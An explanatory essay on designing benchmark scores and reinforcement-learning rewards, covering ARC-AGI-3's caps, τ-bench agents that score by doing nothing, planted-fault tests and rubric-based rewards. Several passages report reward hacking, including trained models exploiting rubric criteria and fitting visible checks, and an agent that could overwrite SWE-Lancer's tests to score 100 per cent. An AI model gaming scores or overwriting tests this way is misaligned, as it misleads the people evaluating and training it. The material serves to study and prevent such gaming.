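The game score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15, because a player can sometimes get through the first level by luck. (The foundation's examples use five levels, although its design rules call for at least six.) A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, so finishing only the first four of five levels earns at most 10/15, or 66.7 per cent. The total score is the unweighted mean of the game scores and can't exceed 100 per cent.

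Under the original rules, The Decoder reported, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and beating it earned no bonus. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the baseline became the median human on each level, and the cap per level rose from 1.0 to 1.15 times the baseline.

### One weak level

According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the cap was set higher because players could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100 per cent. The following invented game, with a baseline of 20 actions on every level, shows how.

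| Level | Weight | Player's actions | h/a | Score with cap at 1.0 | Score with cap at 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 3 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Game | 15 | 89 | | 92.8% | 100% |

The player used 89 actions against a baseline of 100, but under the old cap the game score was (12 × 1 + 3 × 0.64) / 15, or 92.8 per cent. When no level can score above 1, the average reaches 1 only if every level does, so strong levels can't make up for a weak one. With the higher cap, the strong levels offset the weak one, and the average comes to 1.19 before the cap on the game reduces it to 1.

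Removing the per-level cap altogether would have let one very fast level make up for slow play on all the others. If a system found a trick that finished the first level in 2 actions instead of 20, h/a would be 10 and the level score 100. Even with a weight of 1/15, that level would bring the whole game to 100 per cent, provided the system finished the other levels at any speed. The cap on the game score limits how much fast play can compensate for unfinished levels. Without it, a system that finished only the first four levels but hit the per-level cap on each would score 88 per cent instead of 66.7.

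The published rules are inconsistent about the height of the cap. The formula limits h/a to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can score up to 1.3225, but the accompanying text and ARC Prize's documentation both give a maximum of 1.15. If the player in the table is at the cap on the first four levels and slow on the last, the printed formula allows up to 33 actions on the last level without lowering the game score. Applying the limit to the squared value would allow only 23.

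ARC Prize writes that an AI scoring 100 per cent has matched the median human's efficiency on every level of every game. This would be true with a cap of 1.0, but not under either version. Since April, the player in the table also gets 100 per cent, despite being well below the baseline on the third level.

### Which change moved the scores

ARC Prize says the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both humans and AI, but doesn't say how much came from each. For the AI systems of the time, nearly all of the gain probably came from the baseline change, because raising the cap helps only in a game where the system beats the baseline on one completed level and falls short on another. If the system completes only the first level, the cap on the game limits its score to that level's share, just as before.

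An easier baseline, by contrast, raises the score of every completed level below the cap. Suppose the second-best human took 16 actions, the median human 24 and the AI system 48. The system's level score rises from (16/48)², or 0.11, to (24/48)², or 0.25. The foundation made this change because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the best possible result, and a very tight baseline penalized that bad luck heavily.

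Changing the baseline from the second-best player to the median player didn't change the result on every level. The median counts only people who completed the level, and if their number is even, it is the slower of the middle two. With two or three finishers, the median player is therefore the second-best. In five of the 25 public games, at most three people completed the last level, which has the largest weight. The old and new rules choose the same person for that level, assuming the old rule also ranked players level by level.

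The supposed half-point increase can't describe the main leaderboard either, if the scores in the April version of *ARC-AGI-3* follow the new rules. That version gives Claude Opus 4.6 0.50 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40, GPT-5.4 0.20 and Grok 4.20 0.10, and the last three scores are smaller than the increase itself. ARC Prize may have measured the increase on the public games, for which people had submitted nearly a million scorecards.

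### After the ceiling came into reach

Scores have since risen far more than either rule change could explain. ARC Prize's July 2026 page *Claude Opus 5* gives that model 30.16 per cent. In September, its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave Astra 62.7 per cent with one harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9 per cent with another. The lower figure is from the Standard harness, which carries forward notes the model has chosen to keep, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The higher is from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. The Standard figure is the one to use for comparing models.

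Given the caps, Astra's score of 99.9 per cent means it must have finished every level in games of ten levels or fewer. The missing 0.1 per cent amounts to about 0.06 of one game across the 55 games in the test set, whereas failing even the last level of a ten-level game would lower the total by 0.18 of a game. Astra may still have been less efficient than the median human on some levels, because fast levels can offset slow ones within a game.

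The cap hides differences between systems that score near 100 per cent. Two systems that finish every level at the cap get the same total, even if one needs half as many actions. A forum user, momom2, argued that the rules prevent any measurement of superhuman play and make the score nearly a yes-or-no test of matching the best humans. The first objection is right, though the benchmark's stated purpose is to measure how far AI still falls short of people. The second goes too far, since a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline still gets a quarter of the credit, and recent scores are spread across most of the scale.

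The scale is also flat at the bottom. To save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. A level completed just inside that limit scores 0.04, and anything slower scores 0. The foundation calls the lost credit negligible. It is at most 4 per cent on a single level, but stopping also prevents the system from reaching later levels, which carry more weight. Such losses may have been noticeable when the best score was 0.50 per cent.

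### Scales with two anchors

ARC-AGI-3 has one reference point for each level, the human baseline. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOLAB*, use two. Each of their 36 tasks gives an AI agent a working but poor program and between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. The starting program defines a score of 0, and a better solution by a human expert provides the other anchor. For quality measures with natural limits, the score is linear:

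s = (b − x) / (b − r), clipped to between 0 and 1

Here x is the agent's result, b the starting program's and r the expert's, for a measure where lower is better. Speed can improve by a factor of a hundred or more, so tasks about performance use logarithms:

s = ½ × log(b/x) / log(b/r), clipped to between 0 and 1

Suppose the starting program takes 100 seconds and the expert's takes 10. The linear column is only for comparison.

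| Agent's time | Logarithmic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 s | 0 | 0 |
| 100 s (starting program) | 0 | 0 |
| 50 s | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 10 s (expert) | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 s | 0.65 | 1 |
| 1 s | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 s | 1 | 1 |

On the linear scale, the flat stretch begins at the expert's result, so an agent that reaches it can't raise its score by continuing. The logarithmic scale rewards gains beyond the expert's result and reaches 1 when the agent's speed-up is the square of the expert's, here a factor of 100. If the expert had managed only a factor of 3, the score would reach 1 at a factor of 9. Xu and colleagues describe scores near 1 as close to the practical optimum, but the formula doesn't take that optimum into account. The hardware may allow speed-ups beyond the square, which wouldn't raise the score, or it may be too limited for any agent to reach 1.

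An average over both kinds of task is therefore hard to interpret, because matching the expert earns 0.5 on one scale and 1 on the other. If half the tasks used each scale, an agent that matched the expert on every task would average 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6 led the published results with 0.68, which can't simply be read as 68 per cent of expert performance.

The lower clip gives the same zero to an agent that made the program slower and to one that changed nothing. An agent also scores zero if it fails a correctness check or submits nothing that works. The researchers inspected 302 zero-scoring runs by hand to find the causes. Many agents had stopped far too early or had used up their time without a valid solution, problems that need different fixes.

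### When the anchor is wrong

An error in an anchor shifts both the slope of the scale and the point where the score stops changing. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench*, found such an error in their benchmark of 18 problems from student modelling contests. They originally compared each answer with one prize-winning paper. Their main score divides the answer's weighted score by the paper's and clips the result to the range 0 to 1, so an answer that beats the paper scores the same as one that matches it.

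In one problem, a dragon made of linked benches moves along a curve, and the solver has to find the highest head speed that keeps every handle at or below 2 metres per second. The prize-winning paper gave 1.406, but it had checked only whole seconds and missed a peak in between, where a handle would reach 2.26. Twelve models that found the correct value, 1.246, scored 49.82 per cent, and two that repeated the paper's error scored 100. Wu and colleagues corrected the anchor. They now also compare each answer with every available prize-winning solution and average the results.

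### Limiting losses as well as gains

The modelling benchmark's second score measures how much a model gains on a cheap reference model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the original version, the gain is

(R − F) / (O − F), clipped to between −1 and 1

where R is the model's score, F the reference model's and O the prize-winning paper's. With F = 0.6 and O = 1, a score of 0.8 gives a gain of 0.5. A score of 0.2 gives −1, and so does a score of 0. A missing file or a physically impossible answer also gets −1, so an agent whose work is that bad has nothing to lose by submitting nothing.

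Dividing by a very small O − F would turn noise into large gains and losses, so when this gap is below 0.10, the benchmark uses R − F directly and clips it to between −0.10 and 0.10. This creates a jump at the threshold, where matching the paper earns a gain of 1 if the gap is exactly 0.10 but only 0.09 if the gap is 0.09. On tasks with a gap below 0.10, a terrible but possible answer loses 0.10, while a missing file still loses 1.

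The current leaderboard uses a version based on all the prize-winning solutions:

index = 1 + (s − f) / (1 − f), with the fraction clipped to between −1 and 1

Here s is the model's score on a task and f is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score, so an index of 1 means the two models are level. The upper clip never takes effect because s can't exceed 1, but the lower clip does. On a problem about prenatal testing, Flash scored 76.4 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 46.4 and GPT-5.5 29.7. The fractions are −1.27 for Astra and −1.98 for GPT-5.5, and the clip raises both to −1, as it would for any score below 52.8 per cent on this problem.

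With the clip, GPT-5.5's index averages 0.998 over the 18 tasks, about level with Flash. A rough calculation from the published task averages suggests it would be about 0.94 without the clip. The clipped figure is arguably fairer, because the two models' average scores are nearly identical, at 59.75 and 59.81 per cent. When Flash does well on a task, 1 − f is small, so dividing by it exaggerates every loss. The clip keeps two such tasks from outweighing the other sixteen, but it also makes it harder to see how badly GPT-5.5 did on them.

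In this version, a missing file gets an index of −1 and a submitted answer gets at least 0, so an agent always does better by submitting a poor answer than by submitting nothing.

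## Testing a score before anyone optimises it

Some scores give an empty answer more credit than an honest attempt. A designer can check for this in an afternoon by scoring outputs that took no work. Planting faults, changing the weights and running a trial optimisation take longer, so it makes sense to do them afterwards.

### Outputs that took no work

In the running example, the simplest such output is an empty JSON object. It parses, so G is 1, and its coverage is 0. Types and links are shares of the values and cross-references in the file, but an empty file has none, so both are zero divided by zero. If the program returns 1 for each because it found no errors, B is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If the semantic factor also defaults to 1, the empty file scores 0.50, more than the hollow output (0.30) and not far below the incomplete but correct one (0.57).

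Giving empty files a zero isn't enough, because a file with one correct field out of 40 would still score 0.51. A better fix is to calculate the type and link scores as shares of what the document should contain, not of what the file contains.

Other worthless outputs reveal other faults:

| Output | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Empty file | Checks that pass when there is nothing to check |
| Unchanged starting file | Credit for work that was already there |
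| Correct file for a different document | A semantic factor that never gets close to 0 |
| Whole source document pasted into one field | Text matching that ignores surplus |

### The agent that did nothing

The best-known example of a score failing this test is τ-bench, a customer service benchmark that the company Sierra released in 2024. An AI agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow the company's policy. The reward is the product of two checks, each 1 or 0. One compares the final database with the expected one, and the other searches the agent's messages for any information the task requires.

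Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It scored 38 per cent on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35 per cent. In 38 per cent of these tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should stay unchanged. The first check gives 1 because the agent changed nothing, and the second gives 1 because the task requires no information.

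An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, so GPT-4o's lower score means that it sometimes made changes it should have refused. But an agent that never answers gets the same reward as one that reads the policy and refuses. On the retail tasks, where only 6 per cent of requests are impossible, an agent that did nothing scored 6 per cent.

A second worthless agent, which sends the customer the entire database, scored 40 per cent on airline tasks and 9.6 per cent on retail. In a few tasks, the required information is text copied from the database, and the search for it ignores the rest of the message.

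Zhu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Seven of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed had flaws in how they judged outcomes. A trivial agent should score zero, but that is weak evidence that the benchmark judges other answers correctly. An agent that does nothing scores 0 per cent on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, yet they estimate that nearly 12 per cent of BIRD's reference answers are wrong.

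### What later versions corrected

Most of the later corrections to τ-bench concerned its answer keys. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline task whose key required the agent to send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. The corrected key rightly omits the certificate, but as a result an agent that does nothing passes the database check.

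A Princeton leaderboard, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because of such errors. Sierra included many outside corrections in a new version, announced in *τ³-Bench*. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), this version changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks by editing the customer's instructions or the expected actions, but left the ambiguous policies unchanged. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers.

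The benchmark still seems to reward agents for doing nothing. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, found 24 airline tasks with no expected change to the database. On 23 of them, the official program required no information either, so it gave full marks for doing nothing. They call the benchmark τ²-bench, but their version includes the banking tasks that Sierra introduced with τ³-bench. Requiring the agent to state the reason for its refusal would make these tasks harder to pass by accident.

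### One planted fault at a time

A score can give worthless outputs zero and still miss a serious error in a good one. To test for this, a designer takes a correct output, introduces one error and compares the scores before and after. In the running example, deleting a field should lower coverage, and pointing an order line to a missing product should lower links. If the program swaps the net and gross totals, only m can fall, and it won't if it just counts shared words.

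Zhang and colleagues made near-misses by removing one step from a correct solution or slightly changing one value. On 33 τ²-bench tasks, the official program rejected the agent that did nothing, yet accepted at least one near-miss. On average, it rejected only 53 per cent of the near-misses for these tasks.

They also audited Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark of professional work whose collision gate was described earlier. Of the 82 evaluation programs they examined, 27 accepted a wrong output or rejected a correct one. One checks a table of transactions by comparing five totals, so it gives full marks even if the table assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

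The test should also check that harmless changes do not lower the score. An LLM judge used in another benchmark rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 of 500 tasks. A change planted as a defect can turn out to be harmless, so someone has to review surprising results. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 altered outputs, but 34 of them still met every requirement.

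A useful variation is to delete a check from the scoring program and rescore the test outputs. If no score changes, either the test set is too weak or the check is redundant, like the type score in the Structured Output Benchmark.

### Admitting metrics to a reward

Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, made tests of this kind a condition for using a metric at all. They wanted to train a small model to design better web pages. Their candidates were 16 measurements of the displayed page, such as text contrast, and 10 criteria for LLM judges. Each had to pass four tests:

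| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Ranks at least 85 per cent of page pairs as experts do, leaving out differences within the metric's noise |
| Sensitivity | Falls when one fault is added and recovers when it is repaired, on at least 90 per cent of pairs |
| Resistance to traps | Scores a page built to game the metric above one that experts prefer on at most 20 per cent of trap pairs |
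| Stability | Agrees with itself at least 90 per cent of the time when repeated |

Seven of the 16 measurements and six of the 10 criteria passed. The measurements that passed mostly reflect explicit rules or defects that designers name consistently, such as poor contrast or inconsistent components. Alignment, line length and colour palette were among those that failed on agreement or traps. Failed metrics were still used for evaluation but not for reward.

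Some of the rejected metrics had been meant to keep others from being gamed. Using the same gap everywhere can raise a page's score for consistent spacing, and a metric for grouping related items was supposed to counter this. The spacing metric passed and the grouping metric failed, so the reward included the exploitable metric without the one meant to counter it. The designer can't find this problem by testing metrics one at a time, and so also has to run the trap pages through the finished reward.

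The thresholds also leave some room for error. The experts had judged only 240 pairs, and even if all of them could be used to test a metric, a measured agreement of 85 per cent would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. A trap rate of 20 per cent is also an average over known tricks, and a single working trick is enough for an optimiser to game the score.

### The reward and its floor

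The reward for a finished page is

R = G × max(0, Σ wₖSₖ − λ₁P₁ − λ₂P₂)

The four components Sₖ are the share of functional tests passed, the admitted measurements, the judges' criteria and the page's win rate against other attempts at the same task. P₁ and P₂ are deductions for inflated pages and extra turns, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their sizes. For one page built from a written brief, the score is 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.3 × 0.89 + 0.3 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.67 − 0.02 = 0.77.

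Among other things, the gate G requires the page to build and display without errors and includes a no-regression check, which gives zero reward if a repair makes any other admitted metric worse. Without this check, the easiest way to repair a defective section might be to delete it. The check covers only admitted metrics, so a repair can still spoil the alignment.

Choubey and colleagues also required the unmodified starting page to score at most 0.4. The limit matters because an attempt to improve the page can fail the gate and score zero. If a successful attempt scores 0.8 and leaving the page alone scores 0.4, trying gives a higher average score only when it passes the gate more than half the time.

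They chose the weights to respect this limit, but three of the seven task types exceeded it when measured. The worst, at 0.48, was adapting a desktop page to small screens, because an untouched page still passed its functional tests. In the task type where the model revises a page after criticism, an unchanged page earned 0.46 because it could beat revisions that had made the page worse. Scoring only the improvement removes that advantage.

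After training, the mean of six quality measures rose from 0.630 to 0.795 on familiar task types and from 0.598 to 0.700 on new ones. These measures overlap with the reward, so the experts' blind comparisons are better evidence of improvement. On the new task types, experts preferred the trained model's pages to the original model's in 60 per cent of 400 comparisons (95 per cent interval: 55 to 65).

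The pages also became slightly less distinctive, and their score for variety across briefs fell from 0.47 to 0.454. Two metrics that penalise generic design had failed the admission tests because they don't measure quality, and nothing replaced them. Choubey and colleagues did not train a model on the unfiltered metrics, so it is unknown how much the admission tests contributed.

### Changing the weights and thresholds

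Even when every component works, a ranking may depend on choices that another designer could reasonably have made differently. The guide *Sensitivity analysis* distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures how far scores and ranks move when those choices change, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies which choices move them most.

Paruolo and colleagues describe an approach from the JRC tradition in which the analyst varies the weights, the rule for combining components, the treatment of missing values and sometimes the list of components. A program can draw many random combinations of these choices and recompute the ranking each time, which gives each system a range of ranks. Varying the choices together also reveals those that affect the ranking only in combination.

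A small version can be done by hand. Suppose the running example has a fifth output, E, with most fields but no working links: coverage 0.8, types 1, links 0 and m = 0.9. The first two columns of scores use different weights for coverage, types and links. The third keeps the original proportions between those weights but adds meaning as a component weighted 0.2 instead of multiplying by it.

| Output | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | Meaning added at 0.2 |
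|---|---|---|---|
| A, nearly complete | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.892 |
| D, incomplete but correct | 0.570 | 0.530 | 0.656 |
| E, unlinked | 0.540 | 0.594 | 0.660 |
| B, hollow | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.860 |
| C, missing bracket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new weights swap D and E, so outputs move by 0.4 ranks on average. Adding meaning instead of multiplying by it moves them by 0.8 ranks on average and puts the hollow file second. The designer should therefore focus more on how meaning enters the score than on the exact weights. Thresholds should be varied too. A gate at m = 0.5 would fail only the hollow file, while one at 0.95 would also fail A and E and leave D in first place.

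The rankings in real indices often change little under such changes, except in the middle. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) ranks countries and the European Union, and after moderate changes to its weights the new order had a rank correlation above 0.99 with the original. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the choice of weights and averaging rule mainly affected the middle ranks. But the correlation can stay high even when an important rank changes. If the first and second of 30 systems swap places, it is still 0.9996.

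Errors in the answer key add further uncertainty. When Zhu and colleagues allowed for the wrong answers in BIRD, the first-place system could have ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth. They compared the systems' separate intervals, which probably overstates the uncertainty because all the systems answered the same questions.

A stable ranking of existing systems is weak evidence that a score is safe to use as a reward, because those systems may not yet produce the outputs that exploit it. The table should therefore include trap outputs.

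### A short run, watched component by component

The final test is to search for outputs with high scores and check whether they are good. The easiest way is to sample many outputs for each prompt, keep the one with the highest score and ask people whether it is really better. A short training run is a stronger test, and a separate run on each reward, like the probes Li and colleagues used to choose their anchor, can show which reward makes the model's outputs worse.

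The designer should plot each component separately, since the total can rise while the most important component falls, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment. At least one measure must stay out of the reward. For code, this can be a test that runs the program on new kinds of input. KernelBench varied the numbers in its tests but not the shape or memory layout of the data, and Zhu and colleagues found that these limited tests had overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points.

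Choubey and colleagues turned the comparison into a rule for halting training on a task type. They fit one line to the recent judge-based reward and another to a separate score from experts or a judge not used for the reward. If the reward is rising while the separate score is flat or falling, a person reviews the task type. The rule needs a precise second score. If that score is truly flat, noise will make its fitted slope positive about half the time, and the rule will miss the problem in that period.

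Many human checks are also needed. By one calculation, detecting that experts prefer one model's pages 60 per cent of the time takes about 194 comparisons, and detecting a 55 per cent preference takes 783. Reading twenty outputs can reveal a collapse into one-word answers, but not a slow decline in quality.

On familiar task types, the model's scores on the checks it could run while working differed by up to 0.06 from its scores on hidden versions of the same metrics, a sign that it was fitting the visible checks.

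A short test run can miss exploits that take a longer run or a more capable agent to find. In Verma's search experiment, the ungated reward broke down at step 1,302, so a trial of 300 steps would have missed the failure. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100 per cent without solving any task. An agent that does nothing would not have exposed this flaw, and a weak model might never have found it.

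Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their planted faults. Passing shows only that a scoring program can separate the outputs they built, not every output an agent could produce. A designer therefore needs to repeat the trial before using the score with a stronger model or in a much longer training run.

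## Readable scores and scores that are hard to game

A simple formula makes it easier for a designer to trace a fault in a score to the part that caused it. It also makes it easier to work out which behaviour scores well for little effort, so some designers add more rules or keep their rules secret.

### What a reader can learn from each rule

A developer whose system scores badly wants to know why and what would raise the score, while someone choosing between two systems wants to know what a difference of five points means.

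A reader can answer all three questions from a weighted sum. Suppose the running example includes meaning as a component with a weight of 0.2, which leaves 0.4 for coverage, 0.16 for types and 0.24 for links. Output A then scores 0.892, losing 0.04 on coverage, 0.048 on links and 0.02 on meaning. Its lead of 0.236 over output D consists of 0.16 from coverage, 0.096 from links and −0.02 from meaning. Raising coverage by 0.125 always adds five points out of 100 to the score.

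A gate changes none of this for outputs that pass. If an output fails, the reader needs to know which check it failed. If the score is an average, the reader also needs the pass rate.

With the product m × B, A scores 0.801 and D scores 0.57, and how the difference of 0.231 splits between structure and meaning depends on which is replaced first. Starting from D, switching to A's structure adds 0.32, and then switching to A's meaning score subtracts 0.089. In the other order, meaning subtracts 0.057 and structure adds 0.288. Logarithms give the same split in either order. The difference in ln S is 0.34, with structure contributing 0.45 and meaning −0.11. But few readers think in logarithms, zero has no logarithm, and B is itself a sum, so its components still need a separate split.

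When a cap applies, even this split no longer explains the score. If an invented field caps A at 0.5, the parts still multiply to 0.801, and no component accounts for the 0.301 difference. Better links would not raise A's score, but deleting the invented field would raise it by 0.301.

| Rule | How a difference splits | A loses, if coverage falls by 0.1 | Hollow file loses, if coverage falls by 0.1 |
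|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | By subtraction | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Gated sum | By subtraction, if both outputs pass | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Product | After taking logarithms | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| Product capped at 0.5 | Only below the cap | 0 | 0.015 |

In a product, the trade-off between components also depends on the output. One more unit of meaning raises the score as much as 1.1 more units of coverage for D and 6.7 more for the hollow file.

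### The price of a year of life

An exchange rate of this kind caused a dispute over the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to rank countries by life expectancy, schooling and income. Until 2010 the index was the plain mean of three partial indices. That year UNDP changed to the geometric mean, so that a strong result in one dimension could no longer fully make up for a weak one in another. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, give the new partial indices for life expectancy L and yearly income per person Y, in dollars:

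life = (L − 20) / (83.2 − 20)

income = ln(Y/163) / ln(108,211/163)

From these one can derive how much extra income makes up for one year less of life. Under the plain mean it is about 0.103 × Y, the same share of income in every country. Under the geometric mean it is

Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

| Invented country | Plain mean, same bounds | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Income $200, life expectancy 50 | $21 | $1.40 |
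| Income $40,000, life expectancy 80 | $4,110 | $3,670 |

An income of $200 is barely above the minimum of $163, so the poor country's income index is only 0.03. An extra $1.40 raises that index by about 3 per cent, which offsets the loss of one of the thirty years above the minimum.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that the HDI implicitly valued an extra year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that shortened life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year but raised income by 52 cents per person would therefore raise the country's HDI. The switch to the geometric mean had lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. Ravallion objected that UNDP had never discussed these rates in its reports. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, adds that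 most users would not realise what had happened to the weight on longevity in poor countries. UNDP had published the whole formula, so anyone could have worked out the rates, but a reader who saw three equal weights had little reason to try.

Rodríguez, who was head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, the opportunities people have to shape their lives, so the rate at which it trades income for years of life doesn't measure what either is worth. Extra income adds very little to capabilities in a rich country, so it takes a lot of income to match a year of life there. He also argued that a country should give health more priority after an epidemic than before, and a plain mean can't reflect that shift.

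The geometric mean does express it. If life expectancy in the poor country above fell from 50 to 40, the value of a year would rise from $1.40 to about $2, still only a tenth of its value under the plain mean.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that UNDP could not call the exchange rates irrelevant while defending imperfect substitution, because substitution is a matter of exchange rates. He favoured another index that also limits substitution. According to *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, that index has more sensible exchange rates, but the HDI gives more sensible rankings.

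Klugman and Kovacevic also point out that multiplying a component by a constant does not change a ranking based on the geometric mean. Moving a minimum can change it. Lowering the minimum income from $163 to $100 would raise the value of a year of life in the poor country to $4.60, more than three times as much. The designer of any score that multiplies its components should therefore calculate the exchange rates between them for several typical cases and for the worst case, and publish those rates with the formula.

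### The case for a complicated score

A weighted sum lets an optimiser push the easiest component all the way to its maximum. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, therefore treat the sum as only a starting point. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, mainly on writing and conversation, and built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics for the purpose. Their framework adds several rules to the sum:

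- A veto cancels the reward from all other criteria when an output fails a critical one, such as a check for reward hacking.
- Saturation reduces the reward for further gains once a criterion passes a threshold.
- Interaction rules make the value of one criterion depend on another.

Suppose vivid detail has a weight of 0.3 and gains above 0.6 count only a quarter as much. Raising the component from 0.6 to 1 then adds 0.03 to the score instead of 0.12, so improving other components becomes relatively more rewarding.

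Huang and colleagues describe these rules in words but give no formulas, so a reader can't recompute a score. Their early training runs also showed reward hacking, with the model quickly learning to exploit particular criteria. They examined outputs with unusually high rewards, sorted the tricks into types and wrote another rubric to counter them. With this rubric in all later stages, the sudden jumps in reward subsided and they could train for longer. To build this defence, people had to read outputs and understand why they scored well, which is harder when the score is complicated. Huang and colleagues also found that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains.

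The trained model's average on seven benchmarks rose from 65.29 to 70.50. That gain reflects the whole method, including the selection of training data, so it doesn't measure how much the extra rules contributed.

*RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to act safely, compares fixed weights shared by all tasks with weights that an LLM judge chose anew for each task. Across three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores between 0.1 and 3.0 points higher, and usefulness differed by at most one point. The researchers kept the fixed weights because they were simpler and easier to reproduce.

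Some protective rules are also easy to read. *CARE* (2026) multiplies a rubric score by a series of pass-fail checks against known tricks, which is an ordinary gate. A gate of this kind needs care when rewards can be negative, because multiplying a reward of −0.4 by zero raises it. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this with

R = z − v × max(z, 0)

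where z is the reward for how much people would like an image, and v is 1 if a check detects a known exploit and 0 otherwise. An exploit reduces a reward of 0.8 to 0 but leaves one of −0.4 unchanged. Images without the exploit earn nothing extra, so the check does not give the optimiser a new target.

### Secret weights and held-out tests

Keeping a formula secret does not stop a training algorithm from gaming it, because the algorithm needs no access to the formula. It reinforces whatever outputs score well, whether or not they deserve to. Strict grading doesn't prevent this if the rubric leaves something out, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found when strong judges applied the rubric to a trained model's answers. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), judges using the rubric in that study preferred the trained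 model's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

The weights help explain the result. Criteria that check whether an answer includes something carried 90.2 per cent of the total weight, so longer answers could gain points in many ways and lose them in few. Anyone who could read the rubric could have found this imbalance before training.

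Secret weights slow down a team tuning a leaderboard entry, though perhaps not for long. If the team knows its four component scores and the total is their weighted sum, it can solve for the four weights using four sufficiently different submissions, or a few more if the scores are rounded. Secrecy also slows down critics. The published CARLA formula let outsiders work out why early stopping raised scores. Competitors had also discovered this in practice, so keeping the formula secret might mainly have delayed the fix.

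A held-out test hides the questions or answers. This protects against memorised answers, but not against a scoring rule that gives undeserved credit. If the score ignores meaning, a program that writes files with no meaningful content will score as well on an unseen invoice as on a familiar one. Each published result also reveals a little about the hidden test, which teams can use when choosing their next entry.

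Designers can also vary the scoring rule during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the rubric as written but scores a random selection of its criteria at each step, so the model can't rely on any one of them being scored. But if every criterion is equally likely to be left out, the reward averaged over many steps still resembles the original sum. Random selection also doesn't fix faults that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly objects that defences applied during training leave the rubric's defects in place, and argues that designers should repair them before training starts.

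### Gates first, then a simple score

One compromise is to use gates for the few requirements that nothing can offset, use a simple score for the rest, and publish the parts. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes this for records of how an AI system reached a conclusion. Its overall score adds eight measures, such as evidence for the premises and the share of plausible alternatives considered, and subtracts five others, such as overclaiming and cost.

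They warn against optimising this sum directly. A system could list junk alternatives to offset the penalty for overclaiming, or stop early to save on cost. Their rule is "gate, then optimize". Gates first reject records with too many unsupported premises, causal claims based only on correlation, or conclusions more precise than the evidence allows. The sum applies only to the records that pass, and nobody should report it without the separate measures and the list of failed gates. The weights have a version number, which helps readers when rules change, as they did in ARC-AGI-3.

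The gates stop a system from using junk alternatives to make up for an unsupported premise, but junk alternatives can still add points to the remaining sum unless the measure of alternatives also penalises the surplus. Chang and Chang acknowledge that a gate checks what a record contains, not whether it is true, so invented evidence can pass. They propose further tests that don't depend on secrecy. A verdict should stay the same when the order of the arguments changes, and it should change without the decisive evidence. A memorised verdict is unlikely to pass both tests. TRACE offers a design and a plan for testing it, but no measurements of how well the rule works.

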